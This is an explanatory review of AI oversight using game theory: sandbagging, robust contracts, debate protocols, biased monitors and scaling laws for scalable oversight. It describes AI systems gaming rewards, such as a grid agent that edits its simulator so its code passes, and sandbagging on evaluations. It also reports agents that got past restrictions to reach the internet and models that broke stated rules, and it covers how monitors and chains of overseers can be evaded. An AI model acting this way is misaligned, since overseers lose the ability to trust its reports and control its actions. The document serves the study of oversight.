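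A model can score below its true ability even when it isn't hiding anything. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models' abilities by much. An early version of its policy included a safety buffer to allow for growth in capability, similar to the 0.1 added to every score, but Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

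Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists that possibility as a limitation of its assessment. Anthropic's policy allows early safety arguments to rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and sandbagging can undermine such arguments. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers are expected under the policy to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave.

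A developer can also use signs of capability that are harder to hide than a test score. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. A model cannot prevent a finding based on the rate of progress by failing one test. It would have to work below its ability for months, which would make it less useful and give the developer many more chances to notice.

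OpenAI has proposed basing shared capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to fake, because training directly rewards good predictions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and a regulator relying on them would have to trust the developer.

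## Which rules hold up against actions the designer did not foresee?

Most of the models so far start from a list of what the follower can do, but a capable AI system may find actions that nobody thought to list. The Alignment Project, a UK AISI research programme, asks how well safety mechanisms hold up against such actions. One starting point it suggests is a theorem about contracts between a principal (the leader, who sets the pay) and an agent (the follower, who does the work).

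### Paying a share of output

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and nothing about the others. The principal sees only the output and bases pay on it. Neither pay nor output can fall below zero, and both sides care only about their average payoffs. The principal judges a contract by its worst result across all sets of actions that include the known ones.

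Suppose the known action produces an output of 100 and costs the agent 25. If the principal pays half of output, the agent can net 50 − 25 = 25 from this action. It will switch to an unforeseen action only if that also nets at least 25, so its average pay can't fall below 25. The principal keeps as much as it pays out, so it also gets at least 25. The worst case for the principal is a costless action that produces 50, which leaves each side with 25.

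For a general share $\alpha$, the guarantee is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(100\alpha - 25).$$

The first factor is what the principal keeps for each unit it pays, and the second is what the agent can earn from the known action. Their product is largest at $\alpha = \sqrt{25/100} = 1/2$. A share of 30 per cent guarantees 11.7, and a share of 70 per cent 19.3.

Carroll proved that no other kind of contract guarantees the principal more. Suppose the principal instead pays a bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 60. The agent still earns 25 from the known action. But a costless action that produces 60 slightly more than half the time, and nothing otherwise, pays the agent slightly more than 25 on average and leaves the principal with about 5.

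In the proof, a contract is a curve of pay against output. The worst case lies on the edge of the region that the curve spans, and a straight line touches the region there. A contract that follows this line never pays less than the original, so the agent can earn at least as much from the known action, and the principal's guarantee doesn't fall. Removing any fixed payment from this contract leaves the agent with a constant share of output.

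The result holds with only one unforeseen action, as long as that action could be anything. Letting the agent reveal its abilities by choosing from a menu of contracts doesn't raise the principal's guarantee. Carroll suggests that choosing between contracts at random might help. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a related model in which linear contracts again give the best worst-case guarantee, but can fall further behind the optimal contract as the number of actions grows.

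*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies a principal who, unlike Carroll's, doesn't know that the list of actions is incomplete, and an agent that chooses which of its actions to disclose. For example, if the agent hides a way to produce the same 100 at a cost of 5, a principal who thinks the job costs 25 will pay 25, and the agent keeps 20.

### When the agent gains something besides its pay

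An unforeseen action may also give the agent a private benefit of up to $B$, such as computing power it can use for something else. The agent will then accept up to $B$ less in pay. With a half share, its average pay can fall to $25 - B$, and so can the principal's guarantee. At $B = 25$, the agent does as well by producing nothing, so the guarantee falls to zero. If $B$ rises with capability, the contract's critical capability is the level at which $B$ reaches 25.

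The principal can hold out for longer by raising the agent's share. The best share is $\sqrt{(25+B)/100}$, which guarantees $(10 - \sqrt{25+B})^2$.

| Largest private benefit $B$ | Guarantee with a half share | Best share | Guarantee with the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 11 | 14 | 60% | 16 |
| 24 | 1 | 70% | 9 |
| 39 | 0 | 80% | 4 |
| 56 | 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 75 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

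At $B = 75$, the private benefit equals the known action's value minus its cost, and no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

### When an action can cause a loss

The analysis so far assumes that the worst an action can do is produce nothing. UK AISI points out that Carroll's result therefore leaves out actions such as corporate sabotage, which an overseer of AI systems can't ignore. An agent that receives half of the principal's gains bears none of the losses. If sabotage is worth 30 to the agent and honest work is worth 25, the agent prefers sabotage, even if the principal loses 1,000.

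If the principal knows the largest possible loss $D$, it can pay a share of everything above $-D$. Carroll's formula then applies with output measured from $-D$. Without private benefits, the best guarantee is

$$125 - 10\sqrt{100 + D}.$$

The principal's guaranteed payoff falls to 15 at $D = 21$ and to zero at $D = 56.25$. Above that, a principal worried about the worst case does better not to use the agent. At $D = 10{,}000$, the best contract pays the agent about 500 for doing the known job, mostly as a reward for not causing the loss, and guarantees the principal only −880. If losses have no limit, no contract can guarantee the principal a minimum payoff.

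If pay could be negative, the principal could sell the whole project to the agent for 75 and let it bear the losses. A developer can give an AI system negative rewards in training at no cost, but those rewards don't compensate anyone for the damage. They can only discourage the action, and only if the score reflects the harm.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that a designer can write such a score in advance. In one of their examples, a coding agent that manages software for a power grid is scored on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could patch either loophole after seeing it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list beforehand.

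They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe score must contain:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d(V, V_0).$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $V$ is the performance that counts as safe, and $V_0$ is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising a random score. The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V$ and $V_0$. If $p$ is one in a million, $V = 0.5$ and $V_0 = 0.01$, the bound is 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical photograph contains. The bound becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are far rarer than in this example. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are, because an outcome in their model is a whole future history that might take terabytes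 to describe.

The bound also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. The paper extends the bound to groups of similar outcomes and argues that the requirement stays large, but a score that generalises well across groups could need much less. As safeguards, the paper proposes limiting how hard the system optimises, as the penalty in preference training does, or continuing to update the score. It proves that with a suitable score, some level of optimisation beats an uninformed policy, but the theorem doesn't specify that level.

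Another approach limits how many decisions the system can affect. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who asks an AI system which patients need a treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, and treating someone who doesn't is worth −1. The system may be trying to help or to harm. The designer knows how many patients need treatment and chooses which facts about them to reveal.

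Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals a trait that 40 per cent of patients have. At best, the trait picks out exactly those who need treatment, and the designer gets 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system reports that two-thirds of the other group need treatment and nobody with the trait does. This report matches the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer treats the wrong 60 per cent of patients and gets −0.6.

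If only 25 per cent need treatment and the trait picks out 1 per cent of patients, the system can cause the mistreatment of at most 1 per cent. The same trait is a weaker safeguard when half of all patients need treatment, because the system can then get the designer to treat either the 1 per cent or the other 99 per cent. Limiting the share of patients mistreated also would not help if a single bad decision could cause a disaster.

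### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance, but people can rarely write one because they can't think of everything and courts can't verify some of what matters. People may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The paper concludes that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

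They draw on economics to argue that a weaker reward can be better when it covers only part of a job. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Likewise, a self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed if its designer can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. They compare giving an AI system people's true values as its reward to selling the project to the agent. A partial version would add broader results to a narrow score, such as including bad publicity in the reward for a photo-tagging system.

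Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their main proposal on how people handle gaps in contracts. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason. Under their proposal, AI systems would predict which actions a community would condemn and weigh that against taking them. They don't suggest building in a fixed list of norms, since people might not care about the vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies.

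A system that judges each action when it arises could handle many actions the designer did not foresee. But it has to give its judgement enough weight. In Carroll's terms, the cost of condemnation has to exceed the private benefit of the action. In the purchasing experiment described earlier, some models broke a rule stated in their instructions.

### Paying for outcomes or restricting actions

An overseer can also permit only the actions it knows about. This automatically blocks any action the designer failed to imagine, which a list of forbidden actions would miss. In Armstrong and Vickers (2010), *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, the principal decides which projects to allow and can check the one the agent picks, but never learns which other projects were available.

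In the running example, a principal who can observe and control the agent's action could permit only the known action and pay 25 for it. The table compares this with paying half of output, assuming the restriction always holds.

| The agent's unforeseen action | Principal's payoff, half share | Principal's payoff, only the known action permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 |
| Costless shortcut, output 60 | 30 | 75 |
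| Better method, output 200 at a cost of 25 | 100 | 75 |
| No output, worth 30 to the agent | 0 | 75 |
| Loss of 1,000, worth 30 to the agent | −1,000 | 75 |

Only paying the agent a share of output lets the principal benefit from a better method. This rule is safe only if the principal measures output correctly. An agent that could fake an output of 100 at no cost would collect 50 for worthless work, and the principal would lose 50 even without sabotage.

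Restrictions require the overseer to recognise actions and block them. If the agent in the last row can get around the restriction more than about 7 per cent of the time, the principal does better not to use the agent. With a possible loss of 10,000, that limit falls to about 0.7 per cent. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet during an evaluation in July 2026 got past restrictions of this kind.

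Permitted actions can also combine into something the overseer did not intend to allow. An assistant that may read customer files and send emails can leak the files. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) therefore requires that a system be unable to carry out a denied action even by combining permitted ones. With 20 permitted actions, there are 380 ordered pairs of different actions and 6,840 ordered triples, so checking each action separately reveals little about what a system can do with long sequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving an agent access only to what its current subtask needs and revoking that access automatically when its behaviour looks suspicious. This leaves fewer combinations to check, but the monitor still has to detect a harmful one in time.

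Bergemann and colleagues treat a prohibition as an infinitely negative reward, which makes prohibitions and rewards easier to compare. They classify mechanisms by how precisely the overseer can measure the action and the situation. If the overseer can measure both exactly, it can get the result it wants. If it can measure only the action, it has to apply the same rule in every situation, so it can't permit deleting a file when that is useful and forbid it when it is harmful. If it can measure neither, rewards are useless.

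Incentives also do little to fix a lack of skill. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents often do harm because they can't handle an unfamiliar task. Giving a customer-service agent a share of output won't teach it the company's refund policy, but capping the refunds it can approve will limit the harm from its mistakes.

The two remedies can work together. If a coding agent works on a copy of the software and can't touch the original, the largest loss might fall from 10,000 to 21. Paying a share of output then guarantees 15, and the agent can still use better methods that fit within the restriction. Tighter restrictions would lower the possible loss further but exclude more of those methods. UK AISI lists finding the best trade-off between harm and usefulness as an open problem.

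## Can a weaker overseer hold a stronger system to honest answers?

Rewarding a system for its output works only if the overseer can measure that output, and a capable system may produce work that its overseer can't check. A reviewer can read every line of a long program and still miss a mistake. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a second AI system to expose the first one's mistakes.

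### Debate and arguments that hide their flaw

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker human judge, who rewards the winner. Suppose one system has written a large change to a program. The other says that one of the functions returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, the second disputes a single step, and the disagreement narrows to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

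Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to short calculations can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to work out alone. But their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that turned out to be important.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Factoring illustrates it. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose the number has exactly two prime factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none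 of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one range must, but not which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the chosen range into ten and the honest debater picks at random each round, the chance that the chosen range contains a factor after three rounds is one in a thousand.

A long argument that is correct looks much the same to the judge. One side says every step holds, and the other says there must be an error somewhere but can't point to it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few flaws. A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, but this gives up the advantage of examining only a small part.

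### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. The opponent, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
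2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities then makes the original claim come out true or false.
4. The prover wins or loses its bet, picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim.
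5. In the last round, a human judges a simple claim directly.

If the estimator assigned probability $p$ to a claim, the prover earns $s(z-p)$ times the round's stakes, where $z$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not. The value of $s$ depends on the prover's bet: 1 if it bets that $p$ is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The prover also gets a small initial reward if its answer agrees with a draw from the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

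In the number puzzle, the estimator can defeat the false argument without finding the flaw. It can say that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every subclaim then has a 90 per cent probability of being true. These figures are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from the first bet. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90 per cent is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero.

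The prover has to be the leader because the estimator's defence depends on what the prover does. To prove that a good estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the prover's strategy and start with an estimator that treats all possibilities as equally likely. They then look for a test, built from the prover's strategy, that can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. If they find one, they adjust the probabilities and repeat the search until no such test remains. An honest prover can safely move first, since telling the truth does well against any estimator. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover changes more slowly.

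The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator.

### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest estimator can use the same method against a true argument. Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. The estimator can call the claim false while doubting each subclaim by only 10 per cent. If the prover splits one of those subclaims into ten more, the estimator can doubt each of the new ones by 1 per cent. The estimator's error on any one subclaim is therefore very small by the time a human judges it.

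Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if doubting each subclaim by at most $\varepsilon$ can make the claim wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The ten-part argument has $\rho = 10$, because doubting each part by 10 per cent is enough to overturn it. Suppose instead the claim is that most of twelve studies find that a drug works, and eight of them do. Overturning this claim requires doubting each of the eight by 25 per cent, so $\rho = 4$.

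The protocol raises the stakes by a factor of $\rho$ each round so that the penalty for the last small error matches the gain from the first lie. This fails if the argument is less stable than the protocol assumes. Suppose the stakes are set for $\rho = 4$, but the prover splits its claim into ten necessary parts, then splits one of those into ten more. The estimator would lose 1/64, or about 0.016, to the prover if it were honest, but only 0.01 if it lied as above. It therefore lies, and the honest prover is worse off than it should be.

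The June 2025 version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting the effect of changes in each subclaim's overall probability, instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

### What the theorem guarantees

With $d$ rounds of splitting, an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold its average payoff to

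$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the estimator's computing budget allows. Lying therefore lowers what the prover can expect.

Real training never reaches an exact best response, so the theorem uses an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. In an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, the estimator's payoff is within $\alpha$ of its best response, and the prover could gain at most $\alpha$ by committing to a different strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is below $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and the prover has stable, answerable arguments for nearly all the questions, then it answers more than $1-5\epsilon$ of them correctly in every such equilibrium. For the theorem to guarantee 95 per cent correct with $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, both sides have to be within 0.00004 of their best payoff, in a game where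 the last bet alone can be worth 1.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The proof gives it a budget of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

calls to the prover's strategy, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round and $n$ is the length of the question. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies this by about 84 million. At a fixed target accuracy, each extra round multiplies it by at least $\rho^2$, because $\eta$ has to shrink with the prover's reward. These are upper bounds, and cheaper estimators may exist.

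The protocol needs far fewer debates than random checking when arguments are stable. With $q$ subclaims per round and $d$ rounds, checking subclaims at random would take about $q^d$ debates to catch a single hidden flaw, while the protocol takes about $\rho^d$ to give a useful training signal. With ten subclaims, three rounds and $\rho = 4$, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000. But an argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has $\rho = 10$, so the protocol needs about as many debates as random checking.

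### Which gap in ability matters

The theorem compares the debaters with each other and requires the judge only to get the simplest claims right. Both debaters can therefore become much more capable than the judge, as long as they can still break their arguments into claims a person can assess. If breaking them down takes more rounds, the honest prover's reward shrinks and training becomes harder.

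A gap between the debaters is more dangerous. Irving says in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, that the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model, because the prover could then use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. An older, trusted model therefore can't simply act as the estimator for a new one. Training two copies of the same model solves this problem, but then the overseer trusts neither copy individually.

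Consistent mistakes by the judge would also break the guarantee, because the prover could steer the debate towards them. Irving mentions that when AI systems propose new safety methods, people may be too ready to believe that a method works.

In the same discussion, Beth Barnes objects that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. It still can't distinguish a true but fragile argument from a false one with a hidden flaw, so it rejects both. This is cautious, but the overseer loses true answers that the system could give but can't support robustly. Proofs are fragile in this sense because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

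The only attempt at training so far had poor results. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long texts, with the prover as leader. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover's policy barely changed. Subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

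Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training changes a model. But their models were small, their debates were short, and the AI judge that replaced the human was unreliable. They also trained the estimator to match that judge rather than to win, and tested no arguments designed to hide a flaw. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard the equilibrium is to reach than of what would happen there.

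### A biased monitor with three kinds of power

If no equally capable opponent is available, an overseer may have to rely on a weaker monitor. In another example by Bergemann and colleagues, the right action $\theta$ is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A strong system sees $\theta$ but has a bias $b$, so it prefers $\theta + b$. The monitor can't see $\theta$ and has its own bias $w$, so it prefers $\theta + w$. But it sees $b$ exactly, perhaps by reading the system's written reasoning. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and $\theta$.

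The human can give the monitor one of three powers. Under the first, the monitor either lets the system act freely or blocks it, and a default action of 1/2 takes effect if it is blocked. Under the second, the monitor chooses which actions to permit. Under the third, the monitor sets rewards by charging the system $2(b-w)$ per unit of action, which makes the system's best response $\theta + w$.

The human's average losses for a monitor with a bias of 0.1 are as follows:

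| Monitor's power | Strong system has no bias | Strong system has bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or block | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving the monitor more power always helps the monitor, but not always the human. A monitor that sets rewards replaces the system's bias with its own. A monitor that can only allow or block does no harm when the system is unbiased. But because it shares part of the biased system's bias, it allows that system to act even though the human would lose only 0.083 if it blocked.

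If the strong system has a bias of 0.3 with probability $p$ and no bias otherwise, the best mechanism for the human depends on $p$. Allow-or-block is best when $p$ is below about 9 per cent, limits on actions are best between about 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards are best above that. Increasing the monitor's bias has the opposite effect. At $p = 5$ per cent, rewards are best if the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, and allow-or-block is best if it is above about 0.08.

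### A menu that keeps the monitor honest

The human can do better still by writing the reward schedules in advance and letting the monitor choose only among them. There is one schedule for each bias $\hat b$ that the monitor might report:

$$r_{\hat b}(a)=\begin{cases}-2\hat b\,a & \text{if } 0\le a\le 1,\\ (\bar a-1)^2-2\bar a\,\hat b & \text{if } a=\bar a,\\ (\bar a-1)^2-2(1-\bar a)\,\hat b & \text{if } a=1-\bar a,\end{cases}$$

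and every other action is forbidden. The first line cancels a bias of $\hat b$, so if the monitor reports the true bias, the system chooses $\theta$. The other two lines permit two extreme actions, $\bar a$ and $1-\bar a$, which nobody wants the system to take. Their rewards are just large enough that the system takes one of them whenever the monitor's report leaves it preferring an action above 1 or below 0.

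Suppose the system's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1 and $\bar a = 1.8$. An honest report gives the monitor a loss of 0.01, because it prefers slightly larger actions. If it reported 0.2, the system's remaining bias would be 0.1, equal to the monitor's own. But the system would then jump to 1.8 whenever $\theta$ is above 0.9, which would raise the monitor's average loss to about 0.056, so the monitor reports honestly. Similarly, overstating the bias triggers the low extreme action.

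The human doesn't need to know the monitor's bias to write this menu. It needs only an upper limit $\bar w$ on the bias's size, and an extreme action with

$$\bar a > 1+\bar w+\sqrt{\bar w^2+2\bar w}.$$

For $\bar w = 0.1$, any value above 1.56 is enough. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the system then chooses $\theta$ whatever the two biases are.

The result depends heavily on the monitor reading the system's bias exactly. If the monitor misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.27 or 0.33, the system takes an extreme action 3 per cent of the time, and the human's loss rises from zero to about 0.021. With the same errors, the loss would be only about 0.011 if the monitor could set rewards freely. The human must also commit to permitting actions far outside the useful range, which would be reckless if one of them could cause a disaster. OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to monitor, which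 suggests that this menu would become less safe as systems improve.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how several systems can check each other when nobody can verify their reports directly. An overseer scores each system's report by how well it predicts the other systems' reports. This rewards honesty if systems with different information expect different reports from the others. They cite Qiu and colleagues (2026), who used such scoring to recover most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive. The method worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert model used in the scoring. However, the theory shows only that honest reporting is one equilibrium, and the systems might instead settle on a shared false report.

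### Measuring oversight in Elo points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with capability by having language models play against each other. In each game, one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent this. Engels and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating, the measure chess players use, for each of the two roles. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

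$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 Elo points gives a 91 per cent chance of winning. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo on LM Arena. They expected the ratings to stay flat for models too weak to play, then rise linearly with general Elo, and flatten again once more intelligence no longer helps.

The first test of this used a version of Nim, a counting game with a known winning strategy. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player that leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. The models wrote programs to play, and their ratings roughly followed the expected curve, levelling off once models had found the strategy. The fit was worse among the weaker models.

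The other four games were closer to real oversight. The last column gives the estimated success rate against a system 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, using the best number of oversight steps.

| Overseer's task | Ratings as general Elo rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a debate | Judge improves, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Find a hidden opponent in a group | Both improve, overseer faster | 13.5% |
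| Spot a flaw planted in code | Both improve, opponent faster | 10.0% |
| Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer improves, opponent stays level | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge that tossed a coin would succeed half the time, so the judge hardly helps at this gap. The rising ratings for judges are more encouraging, since they suggest that a better judge gains more than better debaters do. In the coding game, stronger opponents planted more flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to spot.

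These experiments used models that are now old, and Engels and colleagues told them to deceive. A system that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The debate game also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### When a chain of overseers helps

A developer could also close a large gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. If the chain covers a general gap of $\Delta$ in $n$ equal steps, and an overseer has a lead of $h$ points in the game against an opponent of equal general Elo, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

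$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(\Delta/n-h)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

This is a simplified case of the model used by Engels and colleagues, in which a point of general Elo adds one point to both sides' ratings. For a gap of 800 points, it gives the following chances:

| Overseer's lead at equal strength | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
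| 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Splitting the capability gap between overseer and system into several steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. It helps when the game favours the overseer against an equally strong opponent. If equally strong players have even chances, or the opponent has the advantage, a single step is best. Larger gaps usually need more steps. In the coding game, though, the opponent improves faster than the overseer and eventually overtakes it, so two steps are best for medium gaps and one step for larger ones.

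The model assumes that each success produces a fully trustworthy overseer and that failures at different steps are independent. If an early overseer missed a subtle bias, every later one might inherit it. Even a reliable chain can fail if a developer uses it often enough. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of seven successes in a row is below one half.

### How well AI models judge stronger models

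An overseer might be able to judge work that it couldn't have produced, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard from a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. But in many of those experiments, only the debaters could see the text that settled the question. They could then help the judge by quoting the text, even if the debate didn't help the judge to reason.

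In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with letting the strong model defend its answer without a critic. The last column shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones.

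| Strong model and judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 or +7.3, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

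The last two changes could easily be chance. The pair with the largest gap in solving ability gained about as much as any other, so a large gap did not stop the critic from helping. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs.

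Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. This requires far fewer rounds than prover-estimator debate, but nobody had trained these models to win debates or to hide flaws. Barnes argues that debate experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, which is a much higher standard than beating a baseline.

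A critic can also help during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge assigns the rewards. When a second model criticised the first one's work before the judge scored it, there was less reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designer intended.

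Judging is harder when no test can settle who is right. Elasky and colleagues used only tasks whose answers a program could check, and they leave open whether a critic would also help with work such as designing scientific experiments. That question matters for any plan that uses AI overseers to evaluate new safety methods.

The gap between overseer and system is also becoming harder to measure. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A developer needs to know the size of the gap to plan a chain of overseers. In the example where the overseer leads by 400 points at equal strength, a developer that measured a gap of 800 points would choose four steps and expect a 33 per cent chance of success. If the real gap were 1,200 points, the chance would be 17 per cent.

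## Can the overseer keep its commitment as the other side grows stronger?

An overseer that measures the capability gap correctly still has to carry out the rule it announced. The mechanisms discussed so far mostly assume that it will, and that the follower knows the rule.

### When the follower sees the commitment imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can remove the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain the result with a game like this one between two firms. The leader's payoff comes first:

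| | Follower: low output | Follower: high output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: high output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: low output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both firms choose at once, the leader picks low output because that earns it more whatever the follower does. The follower picks high output, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader picks high output, the follower picks low output, and the leader gets 4.80.

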